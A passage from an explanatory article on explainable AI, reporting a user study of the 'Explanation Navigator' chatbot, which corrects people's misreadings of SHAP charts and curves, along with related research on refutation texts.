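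According to *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, most studies find that refutation texts change mistaken beliefs better than texts that only present the facts, though some find no difference. The benefits may be brief. In an experiment described in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, refutation texts corrected teachers' misconceptions about education at first, but the effects disappeared within a month. The texts also didn't change whether teachers intended to use methods based on those misconceptions.

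The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that applies this idea to whatever the user asks. It uses GPT-5.1 to identify what the user wants to know, then compares this with a list of what the explanation on the screen can and can't show. If that explanation doesn't contain the answer, the chatbot says why and adds one that does. Ordinary software calculates the charts, so GPT-5.1 can't invent the numbers. It can still choose the wrong chart. When the researchers checked 100 questions, it chose correctly for 83.

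### Testing the Navigator

The researchers tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom had limited knowledge of AI. About half saw SHAP charts and the rest saw the curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group also used a limited chatbot that told them why the explanation couldn't answer a question but didn't offer a different explanation. The third group used the full Navigator.

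After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People recognised these unanswerable questions this often:

| Group | SHAP chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that gives the reason | 49.7% | 34.3% |
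| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The gains are large, and all the differences within each column are significant. People answered after the chatbot was removed, so they had to rely on what they had learned. Their scores on the answerable questions also rose. With the SHAP chart, those scores went from 67.6% to 79.2% with the limited chatbot and 80.4% with the Navigator. With the curves, the Navigator raised them by 13.4 points. If people had just got into the habit of choosing "cannot tell", these scores would have fallen. The paper's combined scores for all ten questions aren't always consistent with the separate ones, so the separate scores are the better guide.

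The chatbot groups had another advantage, however. Their instructions were to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and included suggested questions about its limits. They also had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant, and on average they asked barely more than that. Someone who receives a credit decision at home might ask one question or none, and the Navigator can correct a mistake only if a question reveals it. The test came minutes after the conversations, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last longer than it did for the teachers.

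Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand would not have shown most of the improvement. People who used the Navigator were more than twice as good at recognising what the explanations left out as people who saw only the explanations, but they did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand.

### Correction or more information?

The Navigator experiment is the only one of these to test correction separately. Telling people why an explanation didn't contain an answer improved their recognition of unanswerable questions by 21 points for the SHAP chart and 18 for the curves. Also giving them a second explanation added another 16 and 26 points, respectively. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a chart that does contain the answer makes the first one's limits clearer.

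The online test had no group that received the second explanation without the correction. The interviews suggest that such a group would have done poorly, though the extra charts alone might have helped somewhat. The evidence for correcting misunderstandings is still stronger than the evidence for giving people control or a chat format. A study by He and colleagues let people choose freely among five explanation methods, and those who could type any question understood the model no better than those who clicked on tabs. Even the chatbot that brought up people's own reasons made no clear difference, perhaps because it compared those reasons with the AI's and didn't look for mistakes in how people had read the explanations.
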